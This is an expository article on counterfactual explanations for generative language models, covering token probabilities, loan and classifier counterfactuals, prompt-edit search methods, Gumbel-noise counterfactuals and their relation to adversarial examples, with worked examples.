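# Counterfactual explanations for generative models

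## Autoregressive models and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a generative model is a changed input, close to the original, that would have changed the model's output in a specified way. Suppose someone asks a language model for a letter of reference for Maria, a nurse, and the model writes a page about her kindness. If replacing "nurse" with "surgeon" in the request makes such a page much less likely, that replacement is a counterfactual explanation of the letter. It shows that the output depended on the word "nurse", but not what happened inside the model.

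Counterfactual explanations come from earlier work on automated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, where the output is a single score or a yes or no. To apply them to a model that writes text, researchers have to decide what counts as a different output and what counts as a small change. They have done this in several ways, so the name covers a family of problems rather than one algorithm.

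### How a language model puts a number on a text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word. More precisely, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are close to whole words, but the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers splits into 27 tokens. The probabilities of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution.

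To produce text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Models that work in this way, left to right, with each token depending on all the tokens before it, are autoregressive. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the process with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their distribution gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" has joined the text, "the" gets 0.77. Suppose that "fish" then gets 0.60 (an invented figure, to finish the phrase). The probability of the continuation "all the fish" is the product of the three:

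$$0.44 \times 0.77 \times 0.60 \approx 0.203$$

This is the chain rule of probability. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, it reads

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The chain rule is exact because each factor is conditioned on all the tokens before it. It also applies to any response, including one the model never wrote. Anyone with access to the probabilities can feed in a prompt followed by a chosen text and record the probability of each token in that text.

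Products of this kind shrink quickly as tokens are added. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. People therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and the three tokens above contribute −0.82, −0.26 and −0.51, for a log-likelihood of −1.59 nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability, and halving any probability lowers its logarithm by 0.69 nats. Long responses nearly always have lower log-likelihoods than short ones, merely because they have more factors.

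There remains the matter of how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so that the same prompt yields the same response every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The network first computes a raw score $z(w)$ for each token $w$, and the temperature $T$ enters when it turns scores into probabilities, by the formula in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture:

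$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{z(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{z(w')/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the distribution stays as the model learned it. Lower temperatures sharpen it and higher ones flatten it. For the four candidate words after "thanks for", a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.58 and cuts that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02, while a temperature of 2 lowers "all" to 0.35 and raises "that" to 0.15. Flattening can make a text incoherent. In an example from *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024), Mistral-7B at a temperature of 3 produced a sentence about a professor on the phone that strayed to "one half a planet west", even though only the 40 most probable tokens were eligible at each step.

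Sampling makes counterfactual claims harder to state. If a changed prompt yields a different response, the difference may be due to the change or to random sampling. This problem did not arise with the loan models for which researchers first developed counterfactual explanations, because those models always gave the same application the same score.

### The refused loan

*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the idea its best-known form. In its running example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan with £45,000. She learns this without any account of the lender's model, whose internal state may consist of millions of interacting variables. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help the person affected understand why the decision was made, give her grounds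 for contesting it, and show her what to change for a better result next time. The £45,000 figure serves the third aim, and also the second if the lender recorded her income incorrectly.

They wrote with European data protection law in mind, which they read as containing no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since held, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that people do have a right to an explanation, and that telling them the extent to which different data would have changed the result could be an appropriate way to provide it.

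A counterfactual explanation has this general form: the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned another if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible, an idea that Wachter and colleagues link to the "closest possible world" in philosophy. They did not insist on a single counterfactual, because the smallest change may involve something an applicant cannot alter, and several different counterfactuals may help her more than the nearest one.

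"As little as possible" calls for a distance, and raw units will not do, since a pound of income and a year at the same address are not comparable. Wachter and colleagues take the absolute change in each feature, divide it by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), and add up the results:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

To find the MAD of income, take the median income in the data, list how far each person's income lies from it, and take the median of that list. For five applicants who earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000, the median is £30,000, the gaps in thousands are 10, 5, 0, 10 and 170, and the MAD is £10,000. A rise of £15,000 then counts as 1.5. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about £69,000, nearly all of it due to the one high earner, and on that scale the same rise would count as only 0.22. Hence the preference for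 the MAD, which outliers hardly touch. (It has a defect of its own: where more than half the people share one value, as with many yes-or-no features, it is zero and the formula needs a patch.)

Using absolute rather than squared changes is also meant to keep the number of altered features small. Under a squared distance, changing two features by one unit each gives a distance of 2, while changing one feature by two units gives 4, so the search spreads small changes over many features. Under the absolute distance, both give 2, so spreading the changes has no advantage and solutions tend to alter few features. An applicant can understand and act on one or two changes more easily than fifteen.

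The search itself minimises a sum of two terms. With $f$ for the model's score, $c$ for the target score and $x'$ for the changed input, the objective is

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - c)^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving away from the original. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the first term counts relative to the second. In theory, maximising over $\lambda$ rules out any miss, since a large enough weight makes the penalty for any miss exceed the penalty for any move. In practice, one starts with some $\lambda$, solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

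A toy lender shows the effect of increasing $\lambda$. Suppose its score is 0.02 for every £1,000 of income, it lends at a score of 0.9, and the MAD is still £10,000. An applicant with £30,000 scores 0.6. At $\lambda = 5$ the best $x'$ is still £30,000, because any raise would increase the distance penalty by more than it reduced the penalty for missing the target score. At $\lambda = 10$ the best $x'$ is £32,500, at 100 it is £43,750, and at 1,000 it is £44,875. These values approach £45,000, the income that scores 0.9, but never reach it, and a strict lender would still refuse someone who earned £44,875. Someone therefore has to decide how close to the target score is close enough. For example, Wachter and colleagues asked what would have to differ for a patient to have a diabetes risk score of 0.5, and reported counterfactuals that score 0.51.

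### Five law students

The other case uses data on law students. A small neural network predicts each student's first-year grade, on a scale where 0 is the average, from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), law school entrance exam (LSAT) score and race. For five students, Wachter and colleagues computed how these inputs would have to differ for the predicted grade to be exactly average.

| Student | Predicted grade | GPA | LSAT | Race | Change that brings the prediction to 0 |
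|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.1 | 39.0 | white | LSAT of 34.0 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 3.7 | 48.0 | white | LSAT of 32.4 |
| 3 | −0.77 | 3.3 | 28.0 | black | LSAT of 33.5, and white |
| 4 | −0.83 | 2.4 | 28.5 | black | LSAT of 35.8, and white |
| 5 | −0.57 | 2.7 | 18.3 | white | LSAT of 34.9 |

With the absolute distance, none of the counterfactuals change GPA. With a normalised squared distance, the second student's counterfactual lowers both the LSAT, to 33.1, and the GPA, from 3.7 to 3.5. The absolute distance discourages spreading changes across features in this way. The counterfactuals for the two black students include a change of race. Any change increases the distance, so the search would not have changed race unless the prediction depended on it. The counterfactuals reveal this dependence without any inspection of the network's weights.

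In the first run, the optimiser treated race, which is coded as 0 or 1, as a continuous variable and returned invalid values such as 0.1 and 0.2. Race was then fixed at 0 in one run and at 1 in another, and the closer solution was kept. For the first student, this changed the required LSAT score from 35.0 to 34.0, so rounding 0.1 down to 0 without rerunning the optimiser would have given her the wrong score.

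### Taking words away

Martens and Provost asked a similar question about text in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), three years before the loan example. In online advertising, firms want to keep their advertisements off pornographic pages. A classifier identifies those pages, and someone has to explain why it blocked a particular one. Martens and Provost proposed explaining the decision with a set of words on the page such that removing all of them changes the classification, but removing only some of them does not.

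They tried this on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With a limit of 30 words per explanation, they could explain 84 percent of the test cases for a linear classifier, and the smallest explanation had about 15 words on average. One page was labelled "adult" because of six words, including "welcome" and "enter", which are relevant because such sites often open with a page that greets visitors and has them confirm their age. The method was also useful for explaining mistakes. The classifier had missed one page that human labellers considered adult, and removing only "watch" and "bikini" changed its classification to adult.

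A word can be removed from a word count by setting its count to zero, but a feature such as income has no natural value that means "absent". Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, therefore extended the definition from deleting a feature to setting it to some value fixed in advance, such as the average in the data. They also argued for preferring this sort of explanation to the more common practice of giving each feature an importance weight. Take three features, each present with the value 1, and the score $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$, with a positive decision at 1 or more. The score is 22. Shapley values, a standard way to divide a score among its inputs, credit $A_3$ with 10 and the other two with 6 each. But $A_3$ has no effect on the decision, because setting it to zero still leaves a score of 2, and the decision is reversed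 only when both $A_1$ and $A_2$ are set to zero.

### What makes a counterfactual a good one

The basic requirement is validity, which means that running the changed input through the model produces the stated change in the output. The toy applicant at £44,875 fails this requirement if the lender is strict, and so would the first law student if her race code were rounded and her LSAT left at 35.0.

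Minimality means that no valid changed input lies closer to the original under the chosen distance. Irreducibility is a weaker condition, requiring only that no proper subset of the changes would suffice. For example, a made-up spam filter adds up word weights and flags a message whose total exceeds 6.5. A message contains "prize" (weight 5), "claim" (3) and "now" (3), totalling 11. Removing "prize" leaves 6, and removing "claim" and "now" together leaves 5, so either clears the message. Removing only "claim" or only "now" leaves 8, which does not. Both sets of removals are therefore irreducible, but if distance is the number of words removed, only removing "prize" is minimal. A minimal set of changes is also irreducible whenever each change adds to the distance, because undoing a superfluous change would give a closer input that still works.

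Papers use these words inconsistently. Martens and Provost call a set "minimal" when it is irreducible, and "minimum-sized" when no smaller one exists. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses "minimality" for the smallest number of changes and "similarity" for the smallest distance.

Plausibility, finally, means that the changed input resembles inputs that occur in real data. The race code of 0.1 is obviously implausible, but researchers disagree about how to judge less obvious cases, as Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024) point out in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*: some measure the average distance to the data, some accept anything in the region spanned by the nearest real cases, and others train a separate model to estimate how probable the input is. Plausibility can also conflict with closeness. For one refused applicant in a German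 credit dataset, several methods designed for plausible answers shortened the loan by a year or more, and another reduced it to less than a third of the amount. A search that stayed close to the original application shortened the loan by one month and changed three features in all.

Closeness to the original input does not by itself make a counterfactual a reliable explanation. Image classifiers are prone to adversarial perturbations, which are barely visible changes to a picture that flip the label the classifier assigns. Wachter and colleagues regarded these as counterfactuals. They suspected that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images, and thought that researchers would have to learn to characterise such spaces before counterfactuals could be reliable explanations in them. The same concern applies to text, because most word substitutions produce sentences that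 nobody would write.

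## The smallest change that moves the output past a threshold

A lender's model returns a score, so it is clear what a change of income has to move. With a language model, someone must first choose the quantity. It may be the probability of one particular response, such as the page about Maria's kindness, or the rate at which responses have some property, such as praising kindness at all. The likelihood shift is the change in this quantity when an edit replaces part of the prompt. Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the changed one, $d(x, x')$ for the distance between them and $s(x, x')$ for the shift, counted as positive in the direction of interest. A counterfactual explanation is then a solution of

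$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x, x') \ge \delta.$$

The threshold $\delta$ sets how large a shift in the output must be to count. If it is very low, trivial edits qualify, and if it is very high, perhaps none do. Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, pose the problem for language models in this form. Their $d$ is a distance, although they call it a similarity. They minimise it, and in their experiments it counts how many times the search has masked a piece of the prompt and filled the gap with new text.

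### Three forms of the problem

One can also turn the problem round, fix a budget $D$ for the distance, and look for the largest shift within it:

$$\max_{x'} \; s(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le D.$$

This suits someone who wants to know how much a one-word edit can do. The penalty form drops both limits and trades distance against shift at a fixed rate $\lambda$:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') - \lambda \, s(x, x').$$

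Penalty forms are common for classifiers. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Training* that most methods minimise a sum of this kind by gradient descent, which needs a single objective function.

The three forms can give different answers. Suppose a model is given the prompt "Write a letter of reference for Maria, a nurse who comforts dying patients", and 90 percent of its letters praise her kindness before her skill. The table lists five possible edits to the prompt, with invented figures. Distance is the number of words that differ from the original prompt, and shift is the fall in the share of letters that praise kindness first.

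| Edit | New wording after "Maria," | Distance | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a nurse who treats dying patients | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | a nurse who vaccinates healthy patients | 2 | 0.35 |
| C | a nurse who runs clinical trials | 3 | 0.60 |
| D | a nurse with ten years' experience | 4 | 0.50 |
| E | an engineer with three patents pending | 6 | 0.80 |

With a threshold of 0.30, the closest edit that qualifies is B, since A moves the share by only 0.25. With a budget of three words and no threshold, the answer is C. The answers differ only because of the numbers chosen. A budget of two words would also give B, and a threshold of 0.60 would give C. If no two edits tie, every edit that solves the problem for some threshold also solves the reversed problem for some budget.

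The penalty form is more limited. When $\lambda$ is below 4, the best choice is to leave the prompt alone. Between 4 and about 5.7 it is A, from there to 15 it is C, and above 15 it is E. No weight gives B, because B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 10 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 4. On a plot with distance along the bottom and shift up the side, B lies under the straight line from A to C, and a weighted sum can reach only the edits on the outer edge of the plot. Someone who needs a shift of 0.30 will therefore get either A, which falls short, or C, which replaces one word more than necessary. (D loses under all three forms, because C is closer and shifts more.)

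Penalising the squared gap from a target, as Wachter and colleagues did, doesn't help either. With a target shift of 0.30, A and B both miss by 0.05, and A is closer to the original, so the search picks A at any weight. Raising the weight worked better for the loan because income can vary by a penny, but here there are no candidates between A and B. Penalising only the shortfall, $\lambda \max(0, \delta - s)$, works. With a weight above 20, the search picks B, and the penalty in effect acts as the threshold again.

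Some work on language models also uses weighted sums. One of the scores that Luss and colleagues use adds 0.2 times the similarity of the original and changed prompts to 0.8 times the dissimilarity of their responses. They require this sum to pass a threshold, so the similarity of the prompts can contribute up to 0.2 towards it.

### Why it is not enough for the output to differ

For a classifier, the condition on the output can simply be that the label changes. The equivalent condition for a text generator, that the response changes, is far too easy to satisfy. When the software samples, running the same prompt again will usually produce a different response, so the condition can be met without changing the prompt. Greedy decoding removes that problem, but a prompt edit that turned "kind" into "caring" in the third paragraph of Maria's letter would still count as much as one that turned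 the letter into a refusal.

Structured solutions, such as routes across a map, fall between labels and free text. *CF-OPT* (2024) covers models that output such solutions, each with a cost, and replaces the flipped label with conditions on cost. One can look for an input that gives a chosen alternative a lower cost than the original solution, makes that alternative the lowest-cost solution, or makes the original worse than the best solution by some margin $\varepsilon$. Each condition compares solutions and requires someone to pick an alternative or a margin.

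Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, list four difficulties in applying counterfactual explanations to generative models. The most basic is that the output is a whole document, which is neither discrete nor one-dimensional. They therefore explain only properties that a classifier can detect in the finished response, such as toxicity or a political leaning. The generator and the classifier together form one system that returns a number, as the lender's model did. This narrows what the explanation covers, since an edit could turn a warm letter into a cold one without affecting its toxicity. It also assumes that the classifier is good enough, as Goethals and colleagues acknowledge.

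Another difficulty is that order matters. Martens and Provost explained a web-page classifier that treated each page as an unordered collection of words, but to a language model, "the nurse thanked the surgeon" and "the surgeon thanked the nurse" are different prompts. Goethals and colleagues adapt an idea from image explanations, which divide a picture into regions and alter some of them in place. In a prompt, the fragments can be words, sentences or entire documents.

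A prompt, like an income, has no natural value for "absent", so whoever runs the test must also choose how to remove a fragment. They can delete the word, cover it with underscores, or substitute a paraphrase. Unlike deletion, underscores mark where the word was. Deleting "nurse" from Maria's prompt leaves "a who comforts dying patients", and if the letter changes, the broken grammar may be partly responsible.

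The remaining difficulty is that outputs vary between runs. Goethals and colleagues had GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, respond 100 times to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most of the stories had negative sentiment, but some were positive, so the word "horrible" did not by itself determine whether a story was negative or positive. Removing the word raised the average sentiment above zero, but many stories were still negative. The removal therefore explains the average sentiment, but it would not be an explanation for a user who wanted very negative stories almost never to occur. Goethals and colleagues are also less strict about the size of a change than the constrained problem above, requiring only that an explanation be irreducible.

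### A score for two responses

Checking a loan counterfactual requires only the changed application, because an income of £45,000 scores 0.9 whatever the applicant earned before. Open-ended text often has no target that can be named in advance, so the new response has to be compared with the original. Suppose a prompt asks whether raw kidney beans are safe to eat and the model says they are not, but an edited prompt produces "Yes, and they are rich in protein." Someone who saw only the second response couldn't tell that the answer had changed.

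For this reason, CELL computes its score from the original prompt, the original response and the new response. One version of the score measures contradiction. A separate model, trained to judge whether one text contradicts another, estimates the probability that the new response contradicts the original. Luss and colleagues then subtract the model's estimate of the probability that the original contradicts itself, which should be near zero. If the two probabilities were 0.85 and 0.03, the score would be 0.82. Another version measures how much less helpful the new response is as an answer to the original prompt. It distinguishes a fall in helpfulness from a rise because a user may care only about a fall.

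When a classifier rates each response separately, as in the approach of Goethals and colleagues, outputs can be compared by subtracting one share of responses with the property from another. If 80 percent of the responses have the property and the share must fall below 50 percent, it must drop by just over 30 percentage points. Contradiction is a relation between responses and can't be rated one response at a time, so a score on pairs of responses is more general.

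### Attribution, contrastive saliency and fixed noise

Several other techniques connect parts of a prompt to the output, and some go by the same name. Feature attribution assigns each fragment a number, for example "'nurse' contributes 0.3 to the probability of this letter". A reader can't tell from that number what to write instead of "nurse", or whether replacing it would move the output past the threshold. In the three-feature example from Fernández-Loría and colleagues, the feature with the largest weight had no effect on the decision. Luss and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, since attribution highlights the words that keep a response the same and a counterfactual gives a prompt under which it changes.

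Contrastive saliency is a way to explain why a model preferred one token to another. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) give GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from" and use the method to explain why it continues with "barking" instead of "crying". They find that the word "dog" favours "barking", but that "stop" is the word that matters when the alternative is "walking".

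In one version of the method, they erase an input token $x_i$ and record how much the model's output $q$ for the actual token $y_t$ falls, minus how much it falls for the alternative, $y_f$:

$$S^*(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big].$$

Suppose "barking" starts with a probability of 0.20 and "crying" with 0.01. Erasing "from" lowers them to 0.01 and 0, because hardly any verb in "-ing" can follow without it. Erasing "dog" lowers "barking" to 0.02 but raises "crying" to 0.10. An ordinary erasure score measures only the fall in "barking", so it gives "from" 0.19 and "dog" 0.18. The contrastive score subtracts the fall in "crying" from the fall in "barking", which gives "from" 0.18 and "dog" 0.27. Yin and Neubig tested this on pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word, as when "Katherine" requires "herself"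 rather than "himself". Contrastive scores generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random scores.

The result is still a weight for each token. Yin and Neubig themselves reserve "counterfactual" for the question of how to change the input to make the alternative more likely. Luss and colleagues, however, call their changed prompts "contrastive explanations".

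The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses the word "counterfactual" in a stricter sense. He distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning. Association concerns patterns in what one observes, intervention concerns what happens when one changes something, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened on a particular past occasion if something had been different. When a language model samples its output, that occasion includes the random draws, so a counterfactual in Pearl's sense changes the model or its input and keeps the draws the same.

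*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) illustrates the difference with a model's answer that its favourite colour is blue, "the color of the sea". If "blue" is changed to "purple" and the rest is generated with fresh randomness, the new text may thank the user for asking. With the original randomness, the new text is that purple is the colour of lavender.

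Keeping the randomness fixed requires separating it from the probabilities, which the Gumbel-max trick does. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and chooses the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, which ensures that each token is chosen exactly as often as in ordinary sampling. Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5. The totals are −0.31 and −0.42, so A is chosen. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same random numbers give −0.16 and −0.70, and A is chosen again, whereas a fresh draw would pick B 30 percent of the time. If the edit made both probabilities 0.5, B would be chosen. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator for each token so that they can repeat the draws later.

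Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, change the model instead of the text. They used a version of GPT-2 that had been edited with an existing technique to place the Louvre in Rome. For each existing sentence, they inferred random numbers that could have produced it, then reused those numbers to generate the sentence again with the edited model. A sentence in which Bernard le Gendre established the Louvre in Paris in 1308 became one in which Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108. Of the regenerated sentences, 54.6 percent put the museum in Rome and the rest left it in Paris. The comparison exposes side effects of the edit, such as the new founder, that would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in fresh samples.

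In Pearl's terms, running a changed prompt many times and comparing rates is an intervention, even though researchers on explainable AI call the result a counterfactual explanation. (Under greedy decoding nothing is random, so the distinction disappears.) Fixing the noise removes random variation between outputs and allows a claim about one particular response, but that claim depends on the sampling mechanism. As Ravfogel and colleagues explain, two mechanisms can produce identical probabilities under every intervention and still disagree about what would have happened on a given occasion. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the Gumbel mechanism also favours the original text, because it always raises the probability of the token that the model originally produced. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) makes use of this tendency, adjusting the recovered noise to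 control how closely a rewritten piece of student writing follows the original.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered by an adversarial perturbation, such as a picture of a turtle that a classifier labels a rifle. The search for one is much the same as the search for a counterfactual. DeepFool, an attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Another attack, projected gradient descent, looks for the most damaging change within a fixed radius. In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) treat both attacks, and several methods for explaining loan decisions, as special cases of one penalty problem. They conclude that explanations and attacks can't be told apart by their implementations. Researchers who work on classifiers disagree about whether the two differ mathematically.

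Wachter and colleagues counted adversarial perturbations as counterfactuals but said they differed from others in two ways. Attacks leave the space of real images, and they usually make tiny changes to many variables instead of visible changes to a few. Browne and Swift (2020) reject both distinctions in *Semantics and explanation*. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier, so attacks don't have to change many variables. Adversarial images also still work after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, which is evidence against the idea that they lie outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift argue that finding an adversarial example and finding a counterfactual explanation are formally equivalent problems. For them, the difference is that a counterfactual explanation changes variables that mean something to a person, such as income, rather than individual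 pixels.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, support the equivalence with theorems. The simplest case is a classifier with a linear score, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, which accepts when the score is above zero. The shortest route from a rejected $x$ to the boundary is the change

$$-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

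With $w = (3, 4)$ and a score of −5, the smallest change is $(0.6, 0.8)$, which adds 1.8 and 3.2 to the score and brings it to exactly zero. DeepFool takes this step, and so does the method of Wachter and colleagues with suitable settings. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the changes the two methods proposed for neural networks on two datasets, one about income and one about defendants awaiting trial. Both methods ranked the features in nearly the same order, with average rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.97. But every method in the experiment used the same Euclidean distance and could change any feature, including ones that a real applicant could not alter. The experiment shows that the algorithms agree once the usual differences in distance and constraints are removed, but explanations and attacks may still differ as people actually use them.

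One answer, given in *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), is that adversarial examples and counterfactuals differ only in purpose. Adversarial examples are meant to fool the model, and counterfactuals to explain its prediction. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) objects that a definition should not depend on intent, particularly as a person may want a counterfactual in order to deceive a system. He imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that is always right. For a picture of a 3, one can still find the nearest picture that it labels 9, which is a valid counterfactual. But that picture really is a 9, so the classifier has not been fooled. This classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two concepts must differ.

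Under Freiesleben's definitions, a counterfactual is the closest input to the original that gets a different label, whether or not the new label is correct. An adversarial example must be misclassified, but it only has to be close enough to the original, not the closest.

This argument is sound, but it does not contradict the theorems, because they concern what the algorithms compute, and none of the algorithms compared uses the true label. Freiesleben adds the true label to the definition, which makes the difference mathematical. Whether a given search returns an explanation or an attack then depends on how often the model is wrong near the original input. Leemann and colleagues adopt his criterion and find that the choice of model and distance often matters more than whether the algorithm came from the literature on attacks or on explanations. More accurate and robust models gave fewer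 adversarial results. Altmeyer and colleagues also change the model, by training it on its own counterfactuals, and report that these became up to 90 percent less implausible. Unlike Freiesleben, they use unfinished counterfactuals from the search as adversarial examples, without asking a human for the true label.

Text classifiers raise the same problem. *ExSum* (2022) considers a very positive restaurant review and a copy with typos chosen to reverse the classifier's prediction. The altered review is a valid counterfactual and close to the original, but it is not plausible. It is adversarial by Freiesleben's criterion, because any reader can see that the reviewer still loved the food. A reader can't check Maria's letter this way, because there is no single correct letter to compare with the one the model wrote.

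## Measuring the shift when the output text is fixed

The easiest shift to compute concerns one particular response. Take the page about Maria's kindness, keep every token of it, and ask how probable that same page would have been if the prompt had called her a surgeon. The model doesn't have to generate anything new, only to score the same page after each prompt. By the chain rule, the shift is a sum over the tokens of the response $y$:

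$$\Delta(y) = \log P(y \mid x') - \log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[\log P(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}) - \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before $y_t$. These tokens come from the original response under both prompts, even where the model would have written something else given the changed prompt.

Suppose the page opens "Maria is kind" and we score only these three words. With "nurse" in the prompt, their log-probabilities are −0.3, −0.5 and −1.2, and with "surgeon" they are −0.3, −0.6 and −3.0 (invented figures). The total falls from −2.0 to −3.9, a shift of −1.9 nats, so the opening becomes about 6.7 times less likely. The word "kind" accounts for 1.8 of the 1.9 nats. Someone looking for edits that make the page less likely uses the size of the drop, 1.9, and compares it with the threshold δ.

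The calculation involves no random draws, so repeating it gives the same number. But it doesn't show what the model would have written about a surgeon.

### When the fragment is part of the scored text

Sometimes the changed words belong to the text whose probability is in question. One might score a whole document, or change a word early in Maria's letter to see how the rest of the letter depends on it. Split the text into the part before the fragment, $a$, the fragment itself, $f$, and the continuation, $b$. Its log-probability is

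$$\log P(a) + \log P(f \mid a) + \log P(b \mid a, f).$$

An autoregressive model conditions each token only on earlier ones, so replacing $f$ with $f'$ leaves the first term alone. The total shift therefore has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\log P(f' \mid a) - \log P(f \mid a)}_{\text{fragment}} \; + \; \underbrace{\log P(b \mid a, f') - \log P(b \mid a, f)}_{\text{continuation}}$$

The two parts can pull in opposite directions, as in this invented case:

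| | Original | Changed | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment | −2.0 | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| Continuation | −12.0 | −9.0 | +3.0 |
| Total | −14.0 | −13.5 | +0.5 |

The new fragment makes the rest of the text about twenty times more likely, but because it is a rarer word, the text as a whole becomes only 1.65 times more likely. With a threshold of 2, the substitution qualifies as an explanation if the measure covers only the rest of the text, but not if it covers the whole text.

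For most purposes it is best to count only the continuation, because the question is usually how the rest of the text depends on the fragment. The fragment's own term mainly reflects how common the new words are in that position. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) faced the same problem with *CrowS-Pairs*, a test for social bias. It has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the words that identify a group, and it measures how often a model prefers the more stereotyped sentence. One of their examples pairs "John ran into his old football friend" with "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". A model may give "John" a higher probability simply because the name is more frequent in its training data. They therefore scored only the words that the two sentences share, given the words that differ. StereoSet, a rival test, compared the probabilities of the differing words, which mixes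 frequency with bias.

Scoring the shared words also means both totals cover the same tokens, even if "Shaniqua" splits into more pieces than "John". An unbiased model would score the stereotyped sentence higher in 50 percent of pairs. The three models in the study did so in 60.5, 64.1 and 67.0 percent.

Those were masked language models, which fill a blank using the words on both sides of it. The method does not fully carry over to a model that reads from left to right. In the pair about a discovery "one you wouldn't expect from a female astrophysicist" (or a male one), only "astrophysicist" comes after the changed word, so the continuation term depends on a single word. A masked model can score every other word in the sentence given "female". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) says the test can be used with autoregressive models through log-probability scoring, though it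 warns that newer models may need adaptations. If that means scoring the whole sentence, the frequency of the names affects the score again.

The fragment's term does have a use, which is to show how natural a substitution is. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response with its average over everything that could have stood in place of one prompt token:

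$$A = \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_w B(w)\, P(y \mid x_w)}$$

In this formula, $x_w$ is the prompt with token $w$ in that place, and $B(w)$ is the probability of $w$ given the rest of the prompt. $B(w)$ equals the probability of $w$ after the words before it times the probability of the words after it, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. These two factors are the same fragment and continuation probabilities as before, now applied to the prompt.

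Suppose only "nurse", "doctor" and "surgeon" fit in Maria's prompt, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that the letter's probabilities under them are in the ratio 8 to 2 to 1. The weighted average is 5.5, so "nurse" scores log(8/5.5), or 0.37. Replacing "nurse" with "surgeon" lowers the letter's log-probability by log 8, or 2.08. Comparing with the average gives a much smaller difference because the average includes "nurse" itself. $A$ can never exceed $-\log B$ for the original token, which here is 0.51. A word that the rest of the prompt makes almost certain therefore scores near zero or below, even if removing it would change the response a lot.

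A negative score means that the response would be more likely, on average, with other tokens in that place. Shilpika and colleagues gave a small Llama model a prompt that began with "Passage:" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The model's response was garbled, and the second of the two tokens that make up "Passage" had a negative score. When they changed the word to "Sentence", the model gave a more coherent answer. Their method requires a term for every token in the vocabulary, and they applied it only to models with up to about 1.7 billion parameters.

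### Length, averages and alternatives

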